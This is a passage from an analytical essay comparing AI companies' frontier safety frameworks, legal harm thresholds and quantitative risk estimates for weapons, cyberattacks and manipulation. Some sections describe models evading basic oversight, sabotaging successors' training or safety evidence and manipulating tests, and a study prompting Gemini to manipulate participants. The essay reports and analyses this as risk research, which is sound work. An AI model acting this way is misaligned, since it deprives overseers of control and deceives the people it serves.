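| *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic) | No number | No | Left out |
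| *Frontier Compliance Framework* (Anthropic) | Set by SB 53 and other laws | Yes | Listed |
| *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google) | "Severe", no number | Partly | Exploratory capability threshold |

Manipulation returned in the OpenAI document that set a much lower harm threshold, but the lower number does not explain its return. The change left the biological capability thresholds as they were, and a rigged election fits a threshold of 50 deaths in a single incident no better than one of thousands. A framework can also exclude manipulation without a high threshold. Neither Google's framework nor Anthropic's sets a number, yet Google includes manipulation and Anthropic leaves it out.

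The law explains more, though probably not California's, since nothing on SB 53's conduct list resembles election interference. Both compliance frameworks also address European requirements, and OpenAI's doubles as its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. The category more likely comes from that code than from SB 53. Google may also have had European rules in mind, although Flynn and colleagues presented the new level as a product of the company's own research.

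Although manipulation is on OpenAI's list, the company does not yet estimate the probability and severity of its harms, as it does for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It often prefers to monitor manipulation after release. The existence of a legal category seems to have been enough for OpenAI to include manipulation in the document, but it did not solve the measurement problem that may have contributed to its removal in 2025.

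### Two documents or one

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary safety framework and a separate compliance framework. Anthropic does so partly because of how it defines catastrophe. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and declines to adopt any statutory definition. It wants the policy to stay focused on the measures it considers most important rather than cover every legal duty. OpenAI likewise wants to be free to use its own definitions and to go beyond what the law requires.

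As a result, neither of Anthropic's documents lists every risk the company tracks. Cyberattacks and manipulation appear only in the compliance framework, while automated AI research has its own threshold only in the voluntary one. Anthropic also studies some risks that neither document covers, including discrimination and threats to election integrity. Anyone who counts the risks missing from one document would therefore overstate what the company neglects.

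Google appears to have kept everything in one place. In the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, tentatively welcomes this and argues that the other two companies did not need to split theirs.

The strongest reason to worry about the split comes from Anthropic's own case for SB 53, which it praised for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their safety commitments. A promise that appears only in a voluntary policy has less of that protection. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its policy by separating what it would do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious measures that it would recommend to the whole industry but could not promise to take alone. Anthropic announced and explained the change, but it was free to decide whether to make it.

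A single document also has a drawback. If every sentence may have legal consequences, a company has a reason to promise only what it is sure it can deliver. The GovAI commentary finds Google's section on governance thin and its accountability to outsiders limited. Legal caution may explain this, but Google could have written a vague policy for many other reasons.

### A lower tier for smaller harms

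Google DeepMind's April 2026 update made its severity cut-off less all-or-nothing by adding "tracked capability levels" for harm that is "significant but not severe". A model that reaches one of these levels gets a risk assessment and safeguards proportionate to the smaller danger. At the higher, critical levels, Google DeepMind also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

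There are only two of these lower levels so far. The first covers a model that gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to create a material risk of significant harm. The second covers stealth and situational awareness, the abilities a model would need to get around basic oversight. A model reaches this second level when Google can no longer rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

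The GovAI commentary calls the new tier good practice but points out that Google never explains where "significant" ends and "severe" begins. This matters a great deal for weapons, because the two levels are otherwise very similar. The glossary that Google added in the same update uses both words without defining either. Release, with 500 deaths, could count as either significant or severe. The commentary also finds the stealth level vague, because it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

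Even with a clear line, the new tier would mostly help with smaller versions of risks that Google already tracks. Google has not yet set a lower level for cyberattacks or manipulation, though it says it may add more levels. The tier would not help with Small risk or Slow harm, because neither belongs to any of Google's risk domains. Tracking them would require a new domain, and Google says it keeps looking for new domains.

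### Counting raised odds

One of Anthropic's thresholds can be met before anyone is hurt. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. A system meets the threshold if its sabotage could plausibly result in "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic called this threshold "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" in April 2026. In the version in force since July, it is called "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but the test is the same.

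Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. If such tampering raised the probability of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%, and the catastrophe would kill ten million people, the expected number of deaths would rise by 100,000, even though nobody had died and there might be no incident to report. A rule that applies only after casualties occur would not cover this. SB 53 could in principle cover it, since the law applies to risks as well as past harm, but the company would have to connect the altered training to a later incident that met all the other conditions.

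For this threshold, Anthropic promises to publish its assessment of the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring practices and the overall level of risk. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. The argument can be simple while models lack the ability. It gets harder as they improve, because irreversible sabotage usually goes unnoticed and a capable model may be able to detect and manipulate the tests.

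Anthropic gives no figure for "substantially", so two careful assessors could disagree about whether a rise from 1% to 1.1% is enough. The threshold also covers only changes in the probability of a global catastrophe. This excludes the chatbot in Small risk, which causes about 100 deaths a year but makes a global catastrophe no more likely. The word "irreversibly" excludes much the same harms as OpenAI's fifth criterion, including the chatbot's, because a company that found the fault could correct it.

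## How threat models become capability tests

Once a company has chosen which threats to model, it makes little use of the casualty threshold in its testing. The same test score could be consistent with a very small or a very large risk to life.

### Where the death count drops out

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes this process for a model from November 2025. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company looked for scenarios in which the model could help an attacker cause severe additional harm. It estimated the harm in each scenario from published research, past cases, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. Google calls these estimates "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data, but it uses them to decide which scenarios matter most.

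Deaths are considered in the threat models but not in the capability levels based on them. Google sets each critical capability level at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. Its level for weapons uses the phrase "severe scale" without giving a number.

For cyberattacks, Google estimates how much cheaper a model would make a serious attack, a measure even further from the harm. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's goal. Experts estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of the work AI could take over. Halving the cost of an attack might lead to many more attacks, or to hardly any more if a lack of money was not holding attackers back.

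OpenAI's compliance framework begins with 50 deaths or $1 billion, but OpenAI defines its cyber tiers by ability:

- Tier 1: the model is no more useful than public resources, or gives material technical help with known methods of attack.
- Tier 2: the model removes a bottleneck for small organisations, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.
- Tier 3: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

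OpenAI says this system "incorporates risk estimates", but the tiers do not mention money, victims or probabilities. Tier 2 is partly about the volume of attacks, so it can cover many smaller attacks that the definition's single-incident rule excludes.

### Proxies and alert thresholds

OpenAI describes its automated tests as "proxies", meaning that they measure something related to a danger the company can't measure directly. A proxy is usually better at ruling a danger out than at confirming it. A model that fails basic questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through making a pathogen, but one that answers them well may still be unable to. OpenAI therefore adds evidence from expert testers and outside evaluators before making an overall judgement. It also treats the best performance its testers get from a model as a minimum, since users may find ways to get better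 results.

Google calls its tests "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical capability level, so that a model doesn't reach that level unnoticed between full assessments. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework allows it to respond by moving the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is a reasonable way to correct a threshold that was set too low, but it means an alert does not guarantee new safeguards.

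Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google's older test set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. In biology and chemistry, Google used multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, and early results from a controlled trial in a real laboratory with an older Gemini model. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were generally accurate but lacked the detail a poorly resourced attacker would need, and their main benefit was saving time.

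Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed Google's alert threshold for weapons, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not, even though it scored notably higher on one biology benchmark. Google revised its method between the two assessments and says the new one is better calibrated to real-world harm. The revision may well be an improvement, but to check that, outsiders would need to see the harm estimates behind the new threshold.

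### Putting the deaths back in

The alternative is to estimate the expected harm that a model adds. For deaths, the calculation is:

**added deaths per year = (attempts × chance of success × deaths per success, with the model) − (the same product without the model)**

This invented example uses Release, the outbreak that kills 500 people. Suppose there are two attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success without the model and 2% with it. The expected toll is 5 deaths a year without the model and 20 with it, so the model adds 15. The table changes one input at a time.

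| Change to the example | With the model | Without it | Added deaths per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Chance of success with the model is 20% | 200 | 5 | 195 |
| Chance of success with the model is 0.2% | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| The model attracts more attackers, who make 20 attempts | 200 | 5 | 195 |
| Each success kills 5,000 people | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Each success kills 50 people | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
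| Chance of success without the model is 0.05% | 20 | 0.5 | 19.5 |

If the chance of success with the model is ten times higher than assumed, the estimate of added deaths is 13 times higher. If that chance is ten times lower, the estimate becomes negative, which would mean that the model misleads attackers and saves lives. If the chance of success without the model is ten times lower than assumed, the estimate hardly changes, because that chance was already low. If attempts and deaths per success are both ten times higher, with and without the model, the model adds 1,500 deaths a year.

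Whether an attack passes California's threshold of more than 50 people depends on only one of these inputs, the deaths per success. A successful attack passes it in every row except the one with 50 deaths per success, whether the model adds 195 deaths a year or prevents three. Capability tests mostly provide evidence about the chance of success. Even a perfect test of that chance would leave the number of attempts and the deaths per success unknown.

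### Attempts to estimate the numbers

A few recent studies have tried to fill in parts of this calculation. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) put a casualty figure back into the test. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, asked 527 people with little relevant training to plan attacks on paper, using either an unreleased model or ordinary internet searches. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios had to aim for at least 100 casualties, while the nuclear scenario was about smuggling material.

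One group planned without the model, and another had it from the start. A third group planned without it, then used it to revise their plans on a second day. Experts rated the plans' accuracy and completeness without knowing which ones had involved the model. They also estimated the chance that each plan would deliver a weapon and, outside the nuclear scenario, cause mass casualties. The researchers called an improvement material if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the rating scale, for both new plans and revised ones.

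| Type of weapon | Model-assisted plans rated expert-level for instruction | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties | Material improvement? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 2.6% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 21% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | Not assessed | No |

The chances in the table are for plans made with the model's help. Technical and operational experts rated the plans separately, and each figure is the lower of the two groups' averages.

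The model gave enough expert-level instruction to exceed the researchers' 10% threshold for all four types of weapon, but it materially improved the plans for only one. After Amazon changed the model's training and filters, no results in repeat tests exceeded the thresholds.

This is a much more direct test of danger than a quiz, but it covers only part of the calculation. The attacker's goal is 100 casualties, so the study doesn't distinguish a plan that would injure 100 people from one that would kill 10,000. It also doesn't estimate how many people would attempt an attack. The chances of success are experts' guesses about plans that nobody carried out.

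*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) proposes an automated alternative for estimating biological weapons risk. It breaks a model's instructions into steps, predicts each step's chance of success by comparing its text with similar examples, and multiplies these chances together. Multiplying the result by expected casualties, taken from historical data on relevant weapons, gives a death toll per incident. Small errors in the steps' estimated chances compound quickly. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give a 35% chance of overall success, while ten with an 80% chance give only 11%. The method also treats the steps as independent, so the score will be too low if someone who can manage one difficult step is more likely to manage the next.

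The fullest attempt, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine cyberattack scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by highly capable institutions. SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, led the project. For each scenario, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success, first with little or no AI and then with an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. A simulation drew repeatedly from the range of estimates to produce a range of expected yearly losses in dollars.

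The researchers relied on expert judgement to link benchmark scores to real attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that the relationship between capabilities and risk is too complex to work out directly, and notes that the nuclear industry also relies on experts. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Because each scenario needed dozens of estimates from every expert, the researchers had a language model play five different experts to cover all nine scenarios.

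With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing. They were even higher with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the benchmarks. The hypothetical system is probably the better guide now, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026.

Expected losses fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' reasoning was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, as in the row of the invented example where the model saves lives. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' ranges tended to be too narrow. These ranges left out some of the rare, very large losses that had raised the average without AI, so part of the fall may not be real.

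The human and simulated experts mostly agreed on the chance of success at each step, differing by less than 6% on average. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which capability tests don't measure. The human experts also differed most among themselves on these quantities. For the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They published the figures partly so that other experts could identify which inputs they disagreed with.

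### A test for manipulation

Tests for weapons and cyberattacks can target a recognisable event, such as an outbreak or a break-in. Manipulation often involves no such event, but Google has developed a way to test for it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, personal finance and health.

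Participants first gave their opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, on a question such as whether they supported a policy or which of two health supplements they preferred. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the topic with the model, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Participants then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

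The results depended heavily on the topic:

- **Finance:** the model had its strongest effects here. Both versions changed more people's minds than the cards did, and more people staked bonus money on the investments they had chosen.
- **Public policy:** both versions changed more minds and won more petition signatures than the cards, but did not significantly increase donations.
- **Health:** the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but neither version had a significant effect on what people did. The other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

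Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to another.

In the public policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Yet the model was about equally persuasive either way. Counting manipulative replies would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people. The counts are also uncertain, because the automated judge that produced them was accurate on clear examples but right only 57% of the time on a set of harder ones.

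The researchers could not ethically cause serious harm, so they looked for small effects on individuals that might add up, like the deaths in Small risk, to a large effect on society. For instance, a chatbot that changed the votes of one in a thousand of 100 million users would change 100,000 votes. But Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their studies only partly address the manipulation of groups and societies. To estimate the total harm, they would also need to know how many people a manipulative model would reach, how long the effects would last and how much damage each changed belief would do.

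The studies also can't fully separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, since a good argument may also change someone's mind. In finance, a conversation may have helped people understand the choice better than the cards did. King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google's announcement of the research, that the results do not necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

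A company can test for manipulation before release, although it may need thousands of participants. Google used this kind of test to assess Gemini 3 Pro. The model was more manipulative than the non-AI comparison but not significantly more manipulative than earlier models, and it stayed below the alert threshold.

### Capability as a substitute for risk

Critics object that companies use capability thresholds instead of stating the risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes a model's dangerous capability as a hazard, a potential source of harm. Risk also depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, use a similar definition from an international safety standard and argue that AI companies' practices often don't fit established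 risk management.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company stated the maximum risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity, and every company scored below 25% on it. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Outsiders then have to guess from a company's safeguards how much risk it accepts, and may not notice if it starts to accept more.

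The scores rate written commitments, so a company may do better in practice than its framework suggests. Several people who worked on the review also worked on the cyber risk models, so the criticism and the proposed alternative come partly from the same group.

The main reply is that nobody can yet estimate the likelihood well enough. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that this is why studies of how much a model helps people are so common for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google does not estimate the harm from automated AI research at all, for the similar reason that those threats are abstract and have no historical data. The disagreements among Murray and colleagues' experts support this reply, at least if the goal is a single reliable figure.

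Uncertainty is a weaker reason for publishing no estimate at all. Google already makes rough estimates to rank its weapons scenarios, and it could publish them as wide ranges with the assumptions behind them. Using a capability threshold doesn't remove the uncertainty either. A company that requires safeguards once a model can help a novice has already judged that enough novices might try and succeed to justify those safeguards. In the invented example, safeguards that eliminated the model's contribution would save 1.5 lives a year under one set of assumptions and 195 under another, but the capability threshold would be the same in both cases.

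## How much expected harm a severity cut-off leaves out

A company that ignores every incident below a fixed size may miss very little of the harm from AI or nearly all of it. A $1 billion cut-off is suitable if a few disasters cause most of the harm, but it leaves out most of the harm if that comes from incidents that cost $5 million or $50 million each.

### The tail-share formula

Statisticians often use a Pareto distribution to describe losses that vary enormously in size. The chance that a loss exceeds a size x is (m/x)^a, where m is the minimum loss and a, the tail index, determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Making x ten times as large divides this chance by 100 when the tail index is 2, but only by about 13 when it is 1.1.

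The share of expected harm that comes from losses above a cut-off, T, follows in three steps:

1. The chance that a loss exceeds T is (m/T)^a.
2. As long as a is greater than 1, the average loss is am/(a − 1), and the average among losses above T is aT/(a − 1).
3. The expected harm from losses above T is the chance of exceeding T times the average above T. Dividing this by the overall average leaves (m/T)^a × (T/m), which simplifies to:

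**share of expected harm above T = (T/m)^(1 − a)**

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same result for wealth, as the share of all money held by people above a given level of wealth. The table applies this result to losses of at least $1 million, using California's threshold of $1 billion and the lowest reading of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions", $200 billion.

| Tail index | Average loss | Losses above $1 billion | Share of expected harm above $1 billion | Share above $200 billion |
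|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.1 | $11 million | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 30% |
| 1.5 | $3 million | 1 in 32,000 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 2 | $2 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 0.0005% |

At a tail index of 1.1, one loss in 2,000 exceeds $1 billion, and those losses cause half of the expected harm. A company with limited staff could reasonably concentrate on them. At an index of 2, a company that did the same would ignore 99.9% of the expected harm. A high cut-off is therefore sound only when rare disasters dominate the total.

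The shares also depend on the smallest and largest possible losses. If the smallest loss were $10 million instead of $1 million, the share above $1 billion at an index of 1.5 would rise from 3% to 10%. The 50% figure assumes that losses have no upper limit. If no loss could exceed $1 trillion, that share would fall to about a third.

The formula also assumes that a company ignores all harm below the cut-off. It therefore overstates what the threshold leaves out in areas that OpenAI tracks, such as biological weapons, where safeguards against catastrophic harm also help prevent smaller outbreaks.

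### What past disasters suggest

Researchers have estimated tail indices for several of the dangers that companies test for. Many of the estimates are below 1, where the formula fails because the average loss is infinite. Real losses are finite, but *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) explains that models with an infinite average often fit the data better than models with a finite one. In practice, the average of past losses may never stabilize, because one new disaster can outweigh all the earlier ones.

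To calculate a share of expected harm from such an estimate, an analyst has to assume a maximum loss. With a tail index of 0.7, a minimum loss of $1 million and a maximum of $1 trillion, losses above $1 billion make up about 89% of the expected harm. If the maximum is $10 billion instead, they make up about 53%.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median epidemic killed 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million, and the Black Death alone caused nearly two-fifths of all the deaths. Their estimate corresponds to a tail index of about 0.6, which implies an infinite average, so they capped deaths at the size of the world's population. With this cap, the expected toll for epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths was 20.1 million, compared with a historical average of 13.9 million.

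*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) disputed the evidence for a power law, the family of distributions that includes the Pareto. The historical list of epidemics is very incomplete and includes only the Black Death between 735 and 1485. Corral's own power-law fit gave an index of 0.34, but a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, fitted the data equally well. The choice between them hardly matters for a severity cut-off, because epidemics that kill more than a million people still cause about 99% of expected deaths under the log-normal fit, even with deaths capped at the world's population. The bigger uncertainty is whether natural epidemics are a good guide to deliberate releases.

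Chen and Wang cite tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), which uses losses from 2008 to 2020, also reports indices mostly below 1 across business sectors. Maillart and Sornette estimated 0.7 in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008), but they counted stolen personal identities rather than money. AI could increase small losses' share of the total if it mainly makes small frauds cheaper, or it could make the largest losses worse if a model can break into critical systems.

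Terrorism has a thinner tail. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) used data on 13,274 fatal attacks between 1968 and 2008, and its estimate corresponds to a tail index of 1.4 for attacks that killed at least ten people. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) reports a fit to another database that corresponds to a tail index of about 1.9 for attacks that killed at least 39 people.

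This difference matters much more for a high threshold than for a low one. Among attacks that kill at least 39 people, those that kill 50 or more cause about 90% of expected deaths if the index is 1.4 and 80% if it is 1.9. Attacks that kill 2,000 or more, the lowest reading of OpenAI's "thousands", cause 21% if the index is 1.4 and 3% if it is 1.9. All these shares would be lower if the total included deaths from attacks that kill fewer than 39 people, and 92.5% of the fatal attacks killed fewer than ten.

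| Harm | What the data measure | Tail index | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Epidemics | Deaths | 0.3 to 0.6 | Corral; Cirillo and Taleb |
| Cyber incidents | Losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Nuclear power accidents | Losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Earthquakes | Losses | 0.6 to 1.5 | Chen and Wang |
| Banks' operational failures | Losses | 0.7 to 1.2 | Chen and Wang |
| Terrorist attacks | Deaths | 1.4 to 1.9 | *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*; *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* |

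On these figures, a high cut-off makes good sense for pathogens and probably for cyberattacks.

### The missing figure for AI

AI as a whole has no comparable tail index, largely because the available data do not measure amounts of harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, for example, rates severity on a scale. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats these ratings only as a ranking, since a harm at level 4 is worse than one at level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

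Other studies have similar limits. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) rated the severity of errors by 21 language models and found that 17 of them made severe errors more often than an exponential curve would predict. But its scale has a fixed top level, so it cannot show how bad the worst errors might be. *RiskNet* (2026) fits a power law to the number of news reports about each AI incident, which measures press attention rather than harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that 96% of the autonomous vehicle incidents it examined were negligible or minor. Only three were substantial, too few to estimate the tail of the distribution.

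Two papers give reasons to expect the tail to get heavier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insuring AI agents, finds that incidents seem to be getting rarer relative to use while the largest losses grow. It warns that rare, severe events could come to dominate expected losses if companies do little to control them. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, shows mathematically how small random changes near a critical point could cause a sudden jump in an AI system and produce heavy-tailed damage. His model does not establish how close any real system is to such a point.

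*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes that analysts without AI data borrow a loss distribution from a similar process, such as conventional warehouse automation, and add a small chance of an extreme failure. Experts choose both that chance and the tail index, so putting their index into the tail-share formula would only reflect their assumptions about rare disasters.

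A single index for all AI harm might not be very useful. An engineered pathogen could kill millions in one outbreak, while a piece of bad medical advice usually harms one person. A cut-off that works well for pathogens could exclude nearly all the harm from bad advice.

### Many losses below the line

The single-incident rule gives no weight to smaller losses, however many there are. A hundred incidents that each cost $900 million would cause $90 billion of damage, but none would meet California's threshold. In general, if n incidents each cause a loss of s, and s is below T, the rule counts none of them, even when their total, n × s, exceeds T.

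Suppose AI causes 10,000 separate losses a year, each at least $1 million, with a tail index of 1.5. The expected total is $30 billion a year. In about 73% of years, no single loss would exceed $1 billion, so a $1 billion cut-off would exclude every loss, even though total losses in those years would average about $29 billion a year.

A rule could instead add up the losses before comparing them with the threshold, as some reinsurance contracts do. But almost any common harm will eventually pass a fixed total, so the rule would need a time limit, and probably a requirement that the losses share a cause.

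### Reasons to give large events extra weight

So far, a loss of $1 billion has counted as much as a thousand losses of $1 million. One good reason to count it for more is that a single large loss can cause ruin. A firm with $1 billion of capital may survive a $20 million loss every year for a century, but a single loss of $2 billion would bankrupt it, even though the total is the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the related point that insurers need much more capital when losses are more variable, even if the expected loss stays the same. For society, ruin could mean a collapse from which people never recover.

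Irreversible harm has a similar effect, because it removes the chance to learn from a mistake and correct it. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives more weight to hazards that could affect future generations or cause severe harm, such as a major explosion in a built-up area. Its 2001 guide to decisions about risk, *Reducing risks, protecting people*, sets out this approach.

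Large events can also overwhelm emergency services. Hospitals may be able to treat 500 patients over a year but not 500 in one afternoon, so more patients die when they all arrive at once. An estimate of a large event's death toll should include these extra deaths. Giving each death more weight because hospitals were overwhelmed would then count the extra deaths twice.

Giving larger losses extra weight can make a high cut-off easier to defend. Suppose a loss of size x counts as x^k, with k above 1 and below the tail index a. The share of weighted harm above T is then (T/m)^(k − a), which is the same as lowering the tail index by k − 1. At an index of 1.5, k would have to be 1.4 to raise the share above $1 billion from 3% to 50%. A loss of $1 billion would then count about 16,000 times as much as a loss of $1 million, instead of 1,000 times, but smaller losses would still have some weight.

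### Limits on accident frequency

British and Dutch safety officials have long had to decide how much worse one large accident is than many small ones. They use FN curves, which show how often accidents kill N or more people. A regulator can draw a limit line on the graph and check whether a site's curve rises above it.

HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. It drew on a review of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE meant the figure as a guideline for major industrial sites and warned that it might not suit very different risks.

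This criterion resembles California's, with nearly the same number of deaths and the same focus on a single event, but only HSE attaches a frequency to the number. If Release, the outbreak that kills 500 people, had a 1% chance of happening each year, its frequency would be fifty times the British limit. HSE also expects companies to reduce tolerable risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so accidents that kill fewer than 50 people still count, whereas California's definition excludes a risk of 49 casualties.

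TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, gives the Dutch limit for a hazardous installation as 0.001/N² a year, where N is the number of deaths. An accident that kills ten or more people may happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more no more than once in 10 million. Ten times as many deaths therefore require a frequency a hundred times lower, whereas a risk-neutral line would require one only ten times lower. At 50 deaths, the Dutch limit is 500 times stricter than the British one.

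Dutch authorities treated this line as a guide rather than a strict legal limit, according to LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local governments. It reports that officials and citizens found FN curves hard to relate to. The country's new Environment Act therefore replaced them with maps of "attention areas", where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Authorities must still consider the risk of an accident that kills ten or more people.

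### Objections to aversion

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. An invented example illustrates this with a risk-neutral line through the British limit. The line permits accidents that kill N or more people at a frequency of up to 0.01/N a year. One site has a yearly chance of 1.5 in 10,000 of an accident that kills exactly 100 people. It fails because the limit at 100 deaths is 1 in 10,000. Another site passes because it stays just below the line for every number of deaths up to 1,000, but its expected toll is about 0.075 deaths a year, five times that of the first site.

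Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, a measure of average harm. This measure can still give large accidents extra weight, but it adds up the harm from accidents of every size rather than failing a site because of one point on its curve.

Giving extra weight to large accidents can also lead to more deaths. If a regulator used the Dutch slope to compare accidents, squaring the number of deaths in each, it would rather prevent one accident that killed ten people than 99 that killed one person each. A defender could reply that the Dutch criterion measures disruption to society as well as the value of each life. But Dutch policy does not apply this extra weight consistently. *How safe is safe enough?*, a study of the country's safety policies, points out that cost-benefit analyses of flood defences give each death equal weight. HSE also acknowledged that there were no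 generally agreed weights for comparing different kinds of deaths.

A strong aversion to large accidents justifies giving accidents more weight as the death toll rises, but it doesn't justify ignoring small ones. A severity cut-off that counts only accidents above 50 deaths gives no weight to one that kills 50 people and full weight to one that kills 51.

### Incentives at a sharp line

A sharp cut-off also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. The firm must then create a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and report detailed information about its staff to the government.

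Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007, looking for breaks in the power law that firm sizes normally follow. They found a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and fewer than expected just above it. American firms showed no similar bulge. They estimated that the rules that apply from 50 employees cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Some productive firms stayed small to avoid that cost, while firms that would have been much larger than 50 employees accepted it.

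The analogy with AI is only partial, because an AI company cannot limit a pathogen's death toll to 49 the way a French employer can stop hiring at 49 workers. But the company does choose which scenarios to model, how to divide a series of losses into incidents, and which figure to use when estimates vary widely. If experts thought a scenario could kill anywhere from 20 to 200 people, a company that did not want to assess it could settle on 45. It would only have to change an estimate to avoid the rules, while the French firms had to give up growth.

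A company might also gain less from avoiding California's threshold, because California does not stop a developer from releasing a risky model. Avoiding its own threshold could save it more, because tracking a risk can be expensive. But companies don't always choose the cheaper option. OpenAI, for example, rated Astra as High for biological risk as a precaution.

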